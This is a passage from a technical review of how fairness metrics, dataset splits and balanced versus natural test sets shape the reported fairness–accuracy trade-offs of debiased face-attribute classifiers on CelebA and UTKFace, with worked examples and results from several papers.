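# Fairness–accuracy trade-offs in debiasing image classifiers on CelebA and UTKFace

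## The two datasets, the fairness measures and the splits

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as blond or not blond. Developers train it on many thousands of labeled pictures, adjusting the network so that it makes fewer mistakes on average. A network that gets 95% of all faces right may still get most blond men wrong, because the training pictures contained too few of them for those mistakes to have much effect on the average. Debiasing methods try to even out such differences, so that a classifier works about equally well for people of different sexes, ages or ethnic groups.

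Researchers speak of a fairness–accuracy trade-off because a classifier that performs more evenly across groups often makes more mistakes in total. How steep the trade-off looks depends a lot on which of several common fairness measures is used, how accuracy is computed, and which pictures both are computed on. Much of this work tests classifiers on two public collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace.

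The target attribute is what the classifier must predict, such as blond hair. The sensitive attribute is the trait across which it should be fair, such as sex. A sensitive group is all the images in a dataset that share one value of the sensitive attribute, such as images of men. A subgroup is all the images that share one value of each attribute, such as images of blond men. Papers tend to call both "groups", which causes confusion. The baseline, which most papers call ERM (empirical risk minimisation), is a classifier trained only to minimise average error, with no debiasing.

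### CelebA

In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built CelebA to develop a network that could recognise facial attributes in ordinary photographs, not to study fairness. It was about twenty times larger than any public labelled collection at the time. They took the pictures from an earlier celebrity dataset, CelebFaces, and had a professional labelling company mark each one for forty yes/no attributes, such as eyeglasses, moustache, smiling, male and young. CelebA holds 202,599 images of 10,177 people and is for non-commercial research only, according to *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the download page of their laboratory, MMLAB, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

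*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, describes CelebA's forty attributes as ranging from the highly subjective ("attractive", "big nose") and the potentially offensive ("double chin") to the more objective ("black hair"). The best network that Liu and colleagues trained reached 98% accuracy on "male" and 95% on "blond hair", but only 81% on "attractive" and 66% on "oval face". Disagreement over what the words mean probably explains a good part of that spread, and some of the labels are wrong.

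Fairness researchers use CelebA as a test by picking one attribute as the target and another, nearly always male or young, as the sensitive one. Two pairings are common. Blond hair with sex is the usual choice when the aim is to raise accuracy on the rarest subgroup. Attractiveness with sex appears in *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) and in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which also uses big nose and bags under the eyes as targets.

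Some CelebA attributes correlate too strongly with sex to be paired with it, because too few faces of one sex have the attribute to measure on. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods that steer a network's internal representations, 99.76% of faces with a necktie and 99.96% of faces with a moustache are labelled male. Park and colleagues chose the target attributes that correlate most strongly with sex or age, but excluded the extreme cases by hand. Their example is heavy makeup, which only 22 men in the test images wear.

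CelebA comes with an official three-way split, which Liu and colleagues made by person. They used about 160,000 images of 8,000 people to train their networks, about 20,000 images of another 1,000 people for a second stage of training, and about 20,000 images of a further 1,000 people for testing. Later researchers use the second part as a validation split, which they hold out from training and use to choose settings. Splitting by person matters because a network could otherwise score well on a test face by having seen the same celebrity, with the same hair, in training.

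For blond hair and sex, the counts in *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a debiasing method that does without group labels, are as follows.

| Subgroup | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All images | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

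The same four test counts appear in *HSFM* (2026), a paper on another debiasing method, and the columns add up to the official split sizes given in *SwordBench*. The training counts vary more across papers. The training set in *HSFM* includes every blond face but only 24,267 of the non-blond ones, to balance the two hair colours. Two papers that both report training on CelebA can therefore have used quite different sets of images.

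*ExMap* also guesses that the official split is random, and *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes its three parts as having the same mix of subgroups. The mix is only roughly the same, since women make up 58% of the training images and 61% of the test images. A three-point gap would almost never arise from drawing 20,000 individual images at random, but it can arise from drawing a thousand people with about twenty images each. The dataset's makers do describe a split by person.

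The CelebA test set has only 180 images of blond men, or 0.9% of the total. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, a figure also given in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022). A baseline that misclassified all of them in training would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Being male also strongly predicts not being blond, since 98% of the men in the training images are not. Ordinary training therefore pushes the network towards using signs of sex as a shortcut for predicting hair colour, which fails for blond men.

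### UTKFace

UTKFace comes from AICIP, an imaging group at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. It has just over 20,000 face images from the internet, of people aged 0 to 116. Each file name contains the person's age and codes for gender (male or female) and ethnicity (White, Black, Asian, Indian, or Others, which includes, for example, Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people). The DEX algorithm estimated all three labels from the image, and one human annotator checked the estimates. The people pictured did not report their own labels, so the sensitive attribute is a guess from appearance and is sometimes wrong.

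Tasks vary more on UTKFace than on CelebA. Jung and colleagues classified faces into three age bands (up to 19, 20 to 40, over 40) and measured fairness across four ethnic groups, leaving out the "Others" category. Park and colleagues instead predicted gender and used a binary sensitive attribute, either ethnicity (Caucasian or not) or age (under 35 or not).

UTKFace has no official split, so each team makes its own. Park and colleagues note this and design a deliberately skewed training set, with validation and test sets whose subgroups are equal in size. Another team could reasonably keep the dataset's own proportions or hold out a different fifth of the images. If one paper reports 90% accuracy on UTKFace and another reports 85%, the difference may come from better training, an easier task or different images. Results can be safely compared only within a paper, where one team ran every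 method on the same split. The file names also don't identify the person, so researchers have no labels for splitting UTKFace by person, as CelebA's makers did with their dataset.

### What a debiasing method does

Jung and colleagues group debiasing methods by whether they act before, during or after training. Pre-processing methods change the training data by repeating images of rare subgroups, generating artificial ones, or dropping some images of common subgroups. In-processing methods change the training itself. Some add a penalty that grows when the network treats sensitive groups differently. Others train a second network to guess a person's sex from the first network's output, and train the first to prevent this. Post-processing methods adjust the trained network's answers without changing the network, for instance by requiring a score of 0.5 to label a woman blond but only 0.3 for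 a man. They take little computation, but they usually need to know the sensitive attribute of every new face, which a working system may not have. Many methods also have a setting, such as the weight of the penalty, that trades fairness against accuracy. One method can then produce many classifiers, and someone has to choose which one goes in the results table.

### The measures

Write Y for the true label (1 for blond, 0 for not blond), Ŷ for the classifier's answer, and A for the sensitive attribute, with a and b as two sensitive groups. P(… | …) stands for a share, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the share of the truly blond people in group a whom the classifier labels blond. Nearly everything rests on two such shares:

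True positive rate: TPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

False positive rate: FPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

The simplest fairness measure ignores the truth altogether and compares how often each group gets the positive label:

Demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)|

Demographic parity may be what people care about in a decision such as who gets invited to an interview, but it is an odd goal for classifying hair colour. In CelebA's test images, 20.2% of the women and 2.3% of the men are blond, so a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of 17.9 points. Closing that gap requires deliberately getting some people's hair colour wrong, a drawback Park and colleagues also raise, and this limits the accuracy of any method that enforces parity.

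The next two measures avoid this by comparing like with like:

Equal opportunity gap = |TPR(a) − TPR(b)|

Equalized odds: TPR(a) = TPR(b) and FPR(a) = FPR(b)

Equal opportunity compares only people who truly have the attribute. The equal opportunity gap would be zero for a classifier that found blond women and blond men equally often, even if it wrongly labelled far more dark-haired women than dark-haired men as blond. Park and colleagues prefer equalized odds because they consider false positives as bad as false negatives for facial attributes.

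Equalized odds is a condition with two parts, though, and a results table has room for one number. Papers combine the parts in different ways. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 90% for women and 70% for men, and a false positive rate of 20% for women and 10% for men. The differences are 20 points and 10 points. Then:

- the sum is 30 points, the version that Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, define;
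- the average is 15 points, the version that Park and colleagues report;
- the larger of the two is 20 points, which Jung and colleagues report next to the average.

All three numbers are called the "equalized odds gap" of the same classifier. Some papers report 100 minus the gap, so that higher is better, which gives this classifier a score of 70, 85 or 80. The abbreviation DEO also varies in meaning. Zietlow and colleagues use it for the difference in equal opportunity, while Jung and colleagues use it for the difference of equalized odds, so DEO figures from the two papers measure different things.

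Papers also differ in how they measure the gap when there are more than two sensitive groups. Jung and colleagues take the widest difference between any two groups, while Park and colleagues average the differences over all pairs. If four ethnic groups have true positive rates of 90, 90, 90 and 70%, the widest difference is 20 points, but the average is 10 because only three of the six pairs include the group at 70%. Adding more groups at 90% would lower the average further, even though the group at 70% would be no better off.

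The plainest comparison is between accuracies:

Accuracy gap = |P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) − P(Ŷ = Y | A = b)|

The accuracy gap between groups can miss large differences in error rates, because errors of opposite kinds cancel. If half of each sex is blond and a classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% for women, but 70% and 10% for men, it is right 80% of the time for both. The accuracy gap is then zero, while the summed equalized odds gap, which adds the differences in the two rates, is 40 points.

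Equal opportunity and equalized odds share a weakness, which Zietlow and colleagues put at the centre of their argument: a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, or answers at random, has no gap on either measure. Making the better-off group do worse narrows a gap just as well as helping the other group, a move that philosophers and lawyers call levelling down. Their advice is to report how well the classifier does where it does worst. Here the distinction between sensitive groups and subgroups starts to bite, because there are two versions:

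Worst sensitive-group accuracy = the lowest value of P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) over all a

Worst-subgroup accuracy = the lowest value of P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a) over all a and y

Zietlow and colleagues use worst sensitive-group accuracy, while "worst-group accuracy" in *HSFM* and *ExMap* means worst-subgroup accuracy. The first is a much milder test. On CelebA's test images, a classifier that labels every face not blond is right for 79.8% of the women and 97.7% of the men. Its worst sensitive-group accuracy is therefore 79.8%, but its worst-subgroup accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every blond face.

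For a yes/no target such as blond hair, the subgroup accuracies contain the same information as each sex's true and false positive rates. Accuracy on blond men is the men's true positive rate, and accuracy on non-blond men is 100% minus their false positive rate. A classifier's four subgroup accuracies are therefore enough to calculate every equalized odds gap and the worst-subgroup accuracy, and adding the subgroup counts gives the other measures too. It would help readers if papers always reported all four accuracies.

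### Natural and balanced test sets

A natural test set keeps the dataset's uneven subgroup proportions. A balanced test set has the same number of images in every subgroup, or weights the images to get the same effect. Accuracy on a test set is the average of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by each subgroup's share of the images, so the same two classifiers can rank in opposite order on two test sets with different shares.

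The following example uses the real counts from CelebA's test split. The accuracies are invented, though they are not far from what papers report.

| | Test images | Baseline | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 96% | 92% |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 99% | 93% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 85% | 92% |
| Blond men | 180 | 40% | 85% |
| **Accuracy, natural test set** | 19,962 | 95.3% | 92.3% |
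| **Accuracy, balanced test set** | equal weights | 80.0% | 90.5% |
| All women, natural proportions | 12,247 | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| All men, natural proportions | 7,715 | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds gap, summed | | 48 points | 8 points |
| Equalized odds gap, averaged | | 24 points | 4 points |
| Demographic parity gap | | 18.5 points | 16.2 points |

Debiasing lowers accuracy by three points on the natural test set but raises it by ten and a half points on the balanced set, with the same two classifiers in both comparisons. The debiased classifier gets 81 more blond men and about 174 more blond women right, but about 843 more non-blond people wrong. The natural set weights each person equally, whereas the balanced set gives blond men a quarter of the total weight, although they make up less than 1% of the images.

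Accuracy falls for both women and men after debiasing. Worst sensitive-group accuracy drops from 93.8% to 92.0%, which looks like levelling down, but worst subgroup accuracy rises from 40% to 85%. The two measures move in opposite directions because non-blond men are so numerous that their six-point loss outweighs the 45-point gain for the 180 blond men in the overall accuracy for men.

The change in average accuracy also flips sign with real classifiers, much as it does in the table above. In *HSFM*, debiasing on CelebA lowers average accuracy from 95.83% to 90.6% and raises worst-subgroup accuracy from 30.6% to 89.2%. A second experiment in the paper uses a reduced version of CelebA with a much more skewed training set, a different network, and a balanced test set of 100 images from each subgroup. There, debiasing raises average accuracy from 74.50% to 89.75%. The two experiments differ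 in more than the test set, so they are not a clean comparison.

A natural test set keeps the proportions of a collection of celebrity photographs, and no one will ever run a hair-colour classifier on a population with that mix of people. The mix affects which classifier scores higher. The two invented classifiers would tie if blond men made up about 7% of the images and the other three subgroups kept their relative sizes. A balanced set is no more realistic, since a quarter of its faces are blond men, but its score does not depend on whom the dataset's makers happened to include, and it rewards a classifier for doing equally well on every subgroup. The natural score is better for estimating how many mistakes a system will make in a place where the proportions are known. If a paper reports only one of the two scores, readers can't tell whether a method has sacrificed accuracy or improved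 it.

Balancing also reduces precision. Jung and colleagues balanced their test sets by drawing the same number of images at random from every subgroup. For blond hair, that would leave at most 180 images per subgroup, or 720 in all, out of nearly 20,000. The alternative is to keep all the images and average the four subgroup accuracies, but the accuracy for blond men still comes from 180 images. One image changes it by more than half a point, and at a true accuracy of 40%, chance alone could shift the measured figure by about seven points in either direction. This may partly explain why the baselines in *HSFM* and *ExMap* have worst-subgroup accuracies of 30.6% and 41.1%, a difference of 19 men, although both have average accuracies just under 96%.

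### What each split is for

The training split is for fitting the network. The validation split is for choosing everything that isn't learned in training, such as how long to train, how heavily to weight the fairness penalty, and which of several trained networks to keep. The test split is only for the final score, after all these choices have been made.

The rule for choosing a model on the validation split matters as much as the split itself. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* kept the model with the highest worst-subgroup accuracy on the validation images, while *ExMap* stopped training the baseline when its average validation accuracy peaked. Blond men barely affect that average, so a baseline chosen by it will tend to do worse on them than it could have. Some of the apparent benefit of debiasing can therefore come from the selection rule alone, and a fair comparison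 would use the same rule for the baseline and the debiasing method.

Choosing a model by worst-subgroup accuracy requires knowing the sex of everyone in the validation split, even for methods whose claimed advantage is that they train without such labels. A column in the main results table of *HSFM* separates methods that use sensitive labels in training from those that use them only for model selection, and flags one that trains directly on the validation split's labels. Training on those labels is legitimate as long as the test images are not used, and it is close to how Liu and colleagues originally used that split, but it gives the method information that the baseline doesn't get.

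Tuning on the test split inflates the reported score. Suppose a researcher tries twenty settings of a method, each with a true accuracy of 85% on blond men. Measured on 180 pictures, each setting's accuracy will typically be off by about 2.7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 90%, five points above its true accuracy. In practice the settings misclassify many of the same pictures, so the gain would be smaller, but the bias would still be upward. Tuning on a validation split also favors lucky settings, but it does less harm because the chosen setting is then scored on fresh pictures, which removes most of the inflation.

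It is even easier to understate a fairness gap this way than to overstate accuracy, because each gap on blond hair includes the noisy rate for blond men. This mainly benefits the new method, because researchers usually try many settings of their own method and far fewer of the baseline, which may have no setting that controls fairness.

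## Debiasing scored on balanced tests: domain-independent training and fair feature distillation

In two early experiments on CelebA, a debiased classifier scored higher than its baseline, so debiasing did not seem to reduce accuracy. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, gave a network separate outputs for men and women and summed them. Jung and colleagues (2021) trained one network to imitate another while reducing disparities between the sexes. Both teams gave rare subgroups extra weight when scoring their classifiers, and a good part of the gain depends on that weighting.

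### Colour and greyscale objects

Wang and colleagues began with objects so that they could control the bias exactly. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They turned some of the 50,000 training pictures grey, so that five classes were 95% colour and the other five 95% grey. They used each test picture twice, once in colour and once in grey.

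An ordinary network trained on this mixture classified 89.0% of the colour test pictures correctly, while a network trained only on grey pictures classified 93.0% of them correctly. The first network had learned to use colour as a clue to the class, but colour did not predict class in the test set.

Fairness and accuracy can't conflict in this design, which Wang and colleagues list as an advantage. They can conflict with face images, because a classifier that ignores the link between sex and blond hair loses information that is useful on a natural test set.

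### Correcting for a different mix

One of the methods that they tried needs no change to the training images. The network learns to predict the subgroup, meaning the target and the sensitive attribute together, and a formula then adjusts its probabilities to the mix of subgroups expected at test time. Write x for the image, y for the target label and a for the sensitive attribute. Bayes' rule gives

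P_test(y, a | x) ∝ P_test(x | y, a) × P_test(y, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". It leaves out a factor that is the same for every subgroup and so can't change which one comes out on top. The next step is an assumption: blond men look the same in the test set as in the training set, and only their number differs. Then P_test(x | y, a) = P_train(x | y, a). Bayes' rule, applied in reverse to the training data, turns this quantity into something that the network already estimates:

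P_train(x | y, a) ∝ P_train(y, a | x) / P_train(y, a)

Putting the pieces together:

P_test(y, a | x) ∝ P_train(y, a | x) × P_test(y, a) / P_train(y, a)

The correction multiplies each of the network's probabilities by the ratio of the subgroup's share of the test set to its share of the training set. On a balanced test set, P_test(y, a) is the same for every subgroup, so the correction reduces to dividing by the training share. The final score for each y is the sum of its corrected values over the sensitive groups.

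CelebA's training counts show how strong this correction can be. Blond men are 0.85% of the training images and non-blond men are 41.1%. Suppose a network gives an image of a man a 10% chance of showing a blond man and a 90% chance of showing a non-blond one. Dividing by the training shares gives 11.7 and 2.2, so the corrected chance of blond is 84%. The correction labels as blond any man to whom the network gives more than about a 2% chance of being blond. If the network's 10% was accurate, the blond label is wrong for nine out of ten such men in the natural test set but right for more than eight out of ten in the balanced one.

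On the object images, which had a balanced test set, the correction raised a single trained network's accuracy from 87.3% to 90.3%, compared with 88.5% for the ordinary baseline.

### One head per group

Wang and colleagues recommend domain-independent training. The network has one shared body, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a separate final layer, or head, for each sensitive group. A training picture of a man updates only the body and the men's head, so the men's head cannot learn that blond faces are usually female.

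At test time, using only the head that matches the image's group gave just 88.9% accuracy on the object pictures, probably because each head had seen very few examples of half the classes. Adding the raw scores of both heads gave 92.0%, and it doesn't require knowing the person's sex.

For CelebA they trained a larger network to recognise 39 attributes at once, everything except "male". They scored it on 34, because the other five, including goatee and necktie, lacked examples of some subgroup. They used mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks faces. For each attribute, they sorted the test images by the network's score, highest first. At each face that had the attribute, they calculated the share of faces up to and including that one that had it, then averaged those shares. The mean over the 34 attributes is the mean average precision. It is related to accuracy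 but needs no cut-off between yes and no.

They then weighted the faces with an attribute so that men and women had equal total weight. For blond hair in CelebA's official test split, a blond man would get a weight of 7.4 and a blond woman 0.54. Faces without the attribute keep their ordinary weight, so the test is only partly balanced.

| Method | Weighted mean average precision | Bias amplification |
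|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.7% | 0.010 |
| Adversarial training | 71.9% | 0.019 |
| One head per sex, matching head only | 73.8% | 0.009 |
| One head per sex, scores summed | 76.3% | −0.035 |
| Oversampling rare subgroups | 77.6% | −0.061 |

Adversarial training, which uses a second network to predict the person's sex, did worse than the baseline on both measures. Domain-independent training gained 1.6 points. Plain oversampling gained more, though it had done worse than the baseline on some of the object tests.

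These differences have no error bars. Wang and colleagues averaged their other results over five training runs, but not the CelebA ones, according to a footnote. The pattern across attributes is some evidence that the gain is real. On the validation images, domain-independent training beat the baseline on 24 of the 34 attributes, including every attribute where at least 80% of the positive examples belonged to one sex. It often did worse than the baseline where the skew was mild, presumably because each head learns from only part of the data.

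Bias amplification, the last column, measures whether a classifier exaggerates an association that is already in the data. For an attribute more common among women it is

P_w / (P_w + P_m) − N_w / (N_w + N_m)

where P_w and P_m are the numbers of women and men whom the classifier labels positive, and N_w and N_m are the numbers who truly have the attribute. For attributes more common among men, the men's numbers go on top. A perfect classifier scores zero.

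A score below zero is therefore not obviously better than zero, although lower scores are usually read as fairer. The two invented hair-colour classifiers from the previous section's table show why. The baseline labels 2,499 women and 147 men blond. Women make up 94.4% of the people it labels blond and 93.2% of those who are actually blond, so it scores 0.012. The debiased classifier labels 3,063 women and 680 men blond and scores −0.114, but 527 of those 680 men are not blond. The negative score comes largely from these false positives, so it is weak evidence of whether blond men are any better off.

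### Fair Feature Distillation

Jung and colleagues wanted to make an accurate but unfair classifier fairer without discarding what it had learned, as retraining from scratch under a fairness penalty would. Their method, Fair Feature Distillation, keeps the old network as a "teacher" and trains a "student" of the same design to imitate only the part of the teacher's features that the sensitive groups share.

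The tool for this is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two clouds of points lie. It needs a similarity score k for pairs of points, here exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when u and v coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy D² between clouds P and Q is then

average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

If the two clouds have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero. The full training objective for the student is

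classification loss + (λ/2) × Σ_y Σ_a D²(teacher's features for class y, student's features for class y and group a)

With attractiveness as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute, the sum has four terms. Two of them pull the student's features for attractive men and for attractive women towards the teacher's features for attractive faces, averaged over both sexes. The averaging should remove whatever in the teacher's features is specific to one sex. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty.

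Jung and colleagues prove two inequalities showing that a small penalty keeps the student's features as a whole close to the teacher's, which should preserve accuracy, and keeps the groups' features close to each other within each class. If the penalty reached zero, attractive men and attractive women would have identically distributed features, and any final layer would classify them as attractive at the same rate. The same holds for unattractive faces, so the classifier would satisfy equalized odds, at least on the data for which the penalty is zero.

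Balanced sampling, in which every training batch holds the same number of images from each subgroup, also matters. Jung and colleagues ran it on its own as a comparison, and also ran the fairness part of the penalty without a teacher. They measured accuracy and both gaps on balanced test sets and averaged the results over four runs.

| | UTKFace accuracy | Average gap | Maximum gap | CelebA accuracy | Average gap | Maximum gap |
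|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (the teacher) | 74.54% | 21.92 | 39.25 | 78.33% | 21.04 | 21.81 |
| Balanced sampling only | 75.23% | 24.33 | 38.50 | 79.67% | 4.87 | 5.22 |
| Adversarial training | 74.67% | 20.42 | 36.00 | 76.10% | 2.51 | 3.34 |
| Fairness penalty, no teacher | 72.42% | 19.50 | 35.00 | 79.84% | 2.58 | 2.98 |
| Fair Feature Distillation | 74.69% | 17.75 | 28.50 | 80.15% | 5.46 | 5.86 |

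The maximum gap of 39.25 on UTKFace means that, in one of the three age bands, the baseline was about 39 points more accurate for one of the four ethnic groups than for another. Fair Feature Distillation cut the gap to 28.5, and no other method in the comparison came close without losing several points of accuracy. Its accuracy gain of 0.15 points on the balanced test is noise, since the standard deviations over the four runs were 1.07 and 0.69, so it made the classifier considerably fairer with no measurable loss of accuracy.

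Accuracy looks better on CelebA, but the evidence for the method looks weaker. Balanced sampling alone produced 1.34 of the 1.82 points gained, with a slightly smaller gap. Removing the teacher lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and halved the gap. Two combinations of adversarial training with older distillation methods beat Fair Feature Distillation on all three CelebA measures, though both lost accuracy on UTKFace. The argument for Fair Feature Distillation is that it did reasonably well on both datasets.

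These tables warrant caution. According to the supplement, the training procedure lowered the learning rate whenever the test loss stopped improving, so the test set had some influence on training. In a few CelebA rows, including balanced sampling combined with distillation, the average gap is larger than the maximum gap (8.41 against 8.27 in one case). This is impossible, so at least one number in each of those rows must be wrong.

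### The same classifiers on both kinds of test

The CelebA tables in both papers report only balanced or weighted scores, so they don't show how either method performs on a natural test set. In *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) retrained both methods on CelebA as baselines for their own method, then scored each classifier on a test set with the same mix as the training data and on a balanced one.

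| Target, sensitive attribute | Test set | Baseline | Domain-independent | Fair Feature Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, sex | natural | 81.79% | 80.67% | 80.93% |
| | balanced | 76.72% | 77.53% | 77.22% |
| Blond hair, sex | natural | 91.60% | 91.42% | 88.50% |
| | balanced | 78.77% | 91.44% | 79.85% |
| Big nose, age | natural | 82.67% | 82.86% | 82.54% |
| | balanced | 75.39% | 73.98% | 75.39% |
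| Pale skin, age | natural | 87.96% | 87.60% | 82.23% |
| | balanced | 88.11% | 90.19% | 87.92% |
| Mean of the four | natural | 86.01% | 85.63% | 83.55% |
| | balanced | 79.74% | 83.26% | 80.09% |

On average, domain-independent training gained 3.5 points on the balanced test and lost 0.4 on the natural one, while Fair Feature Distillation gained 0.4 and lost 2.5. For attractiveness, the task on which Jung and colleagues reported their gain, both methods beat the baseline on one test and trailed it on the other. Fair Feature Distillation also scored below its baseline in a later comparison on CelebA's own test set, covered in the next section.

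The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The baseline's 91.60% on blond hair is weak, since labelling every face in CelebA's official test split "not blond" would get 86.7%, and the baselines in *HSFM* and *ExMap* get nearly 96%. Against a stronger baseline, domain-independent training would probably lose more accuracy on the natural test. Zhang and colleagues also got much less fairness out of Fair Feature Distillation than Jung and colleagues, who invented it. On attractiveness, Zhang and colleagues reduced the equalized odds gap only from 26.2 to 20.2 points, while Jung and colleagues reported a reduction from 21.0 to 5.5. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues set the penalty too low.

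Big nose is the exception, as domain-independent training gained slightly on the natural test and lost on the balanced one. On UTKFace, Zhang and colleagues trained on a skewed set to predict sex but tested on images with a fairly even mix. Domain-independent training had the higher accuracy on both tests, 90.04% to 88.78% on the natural one and 89.81% to 88.53% on the balanced one. The result evidently depends on whether the test set repeats the skew of the training set, which a natural test set doesn't always do.

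### Balanced accuracy under other names

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *README*, introduced the name "equalized accuracy". Several of them later wrote *Fair Contrastive Learning*. For UTKFace they could build a balanced test set, but CelebA's test split is fixed, so they averaged instead:

Equalized accuracy = ¼ × [TPR(a) + TNR(a) + TPR(b) + TNR(b)]

TNR, the true negative rate, is 100% minus the false positive rate, so this metric is the average of the four subgroup accuracies. They used it because bias raises ordinary accuracy whenever the test set shares the training set's skew.

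Their own results are evidence that a balanced score doesn't automatically favour debiasing. On each of four CelebA tasks, a debiased network had lower equalized accuracy than the baseline. For wavy hair, it fell from 59.0% to 52.9%, barely above the 50% expected from chance. The gap between women and men narrowed because the share of wavy-haired people correctly identified fell more for women, from 52.7% to 17.2%, than for men, from 5.5% to 3.8%.

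Zhang and colleagues call the same quantity "fair accuracy" and the natural score "bias accuracy", both loaded names. The term "unbiased accuracy" is common in work on spurious correlations. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) reports it on CelebA alongside "bias-conflicting accuracy", the accuracy on images that go against the correlation in the training set, such as those of blond men.

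"Balanced accuracy" often means something other than equalized accuracy. *FairNVT* (2026), which covers both CelebA and UTKFace, justifies using it on the grounds that the target attribute is often imbalanced. That suggests an average over the two classes, blond and not blond, rather than the four subgroups. The invented baseline from the previous section would score 89.6% on that version but 80.0% on equalized accuracy, because blond women far outnumber blond men and so dominate the accuracy for the blond class.

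How the test set is balanced also matters. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022) gives an example from an income dataset. If the sensitive groups are equal in size within each class but the classes are uneven, a classifier that always predicts the majority class is about as accurate as a real baseline and shows no fairness gap. If all four subgroups are equal in size, the same classifier is only 50% accurate.

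Scoring on balanced sets is still common, though not universal. Majee and Iyer (2026), in *SHaSaM*, used balanced UTKFace validation and test sets, and included Fair Feature Distillation among the older methods in their CelebA comparison. Moslemi, Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, studied how to shrink a training set to a few artificial images, but they adopted the maximum equalized odds gap from Jung and colleagues and balanced the test set for the coloured and grey objects. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) describes skewed training with an unbiased test set as common practice in debiasing. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) instead used a plain 8:1:1 split of both face datasets into training, validation and test images.

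### What repeated UTKFace splits do to the scores

Rosa, Drummond and Harandi (2022) found in *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification* that accuracy stayed stable across UTKFace splits but fairness varied a great deal. They therefore ran every UTKFace experiment on three splits, each with a balanced test set.

On gender prediction, with fairness measured across ethnic groups, the baseline had an accuracy of 93.1% (standard deviation 0.7 across splits) and a maximum equalized odds gap of 10.3 points (standard deviation 3.2). Fair Feature Distillation reduced the gap to 8.0 points. This reduction is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation, so an experiment on a single split could easily have shown the opposite.

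The age task held up better. Rosa and colleagues used stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), which alone raised the baseline's accuracy from about 75% to about 83%, far more than any debiasing method had added. The augmentation did not improve fairness. The baseline's maximum gap was 45.3 points, and Fair Feature Distillation cut it to 32.3, a difference several times the standard deviations of 2.5 and 3.5. Accuracy went from 82.5% to 83.4%, again within the noise.

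Much of the instability comes from small subgroups. Every maximum gap that Jung and colleagues report for UTKFace is a multiple of a quarter point, which is what four runs with 100 test images per subgroup would produce. At that size, a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% on all twelve subgroups would still show a maximum gap of about 12 points by chance, because the measure takes the largest of many noisy differences. Training more networks and testing them on the same images would not remove this effect.

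### For and against balanced tests

Rosa and colleagues argue for balanced tests because an over-represented subgroup otherwise has an outsized effect on the average. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) make a theoretical argument in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, proving that there are always "ideal" data distributions on which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate. The same classifier can show a trade-off on the biased data at hand and none on the ideal data, so they conclude that it is a mistake to measure accuracy on biased data.

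In a simulation from *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020), one group was under-represented in training. A fairness constraint made the classifier 3% more accurate on data with equal representation and 1% less accurate on data with the training mix. Accuracy changed in the same directions on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal records. The paper justifies testing on balanced data by arguing that society is moving away from past injustice, so future data should be more balanced. That is a reasonable hope for criminal records, but it is harder to apply to hair colour, where there is no past injustice to undo.

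Balancing a test set also doesn't correct biased labels. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark on tabular rather than image data, includes a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Methods showed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when scored on the biased labels, but on the unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness. A balanced CelebA test still scores predictions of attractiveness against the labelling company's judgments.

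The most relevant objection to these two experiments is that a balanced test puts the baseline at a disadvantage. A classifier trained on the natural mix learns how common each subgroup is, which is useful when the mix stays the same but lowers its score on a balanced test. A method trained on balanced batches has in effect already been adjusted to the test's mix. The comparison would be fairer if the baseline could adapt too, and the prior-shift formula lets a subgroup-predicting network do that without retraining. On Wang and colleagues' object pictures, that correction alone took such a network from below the baseline to 1.8 points above it, about half the lead of domain-independent training.

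## Fair contrastive learning: CelebA's own test set and a skewed UTKFace

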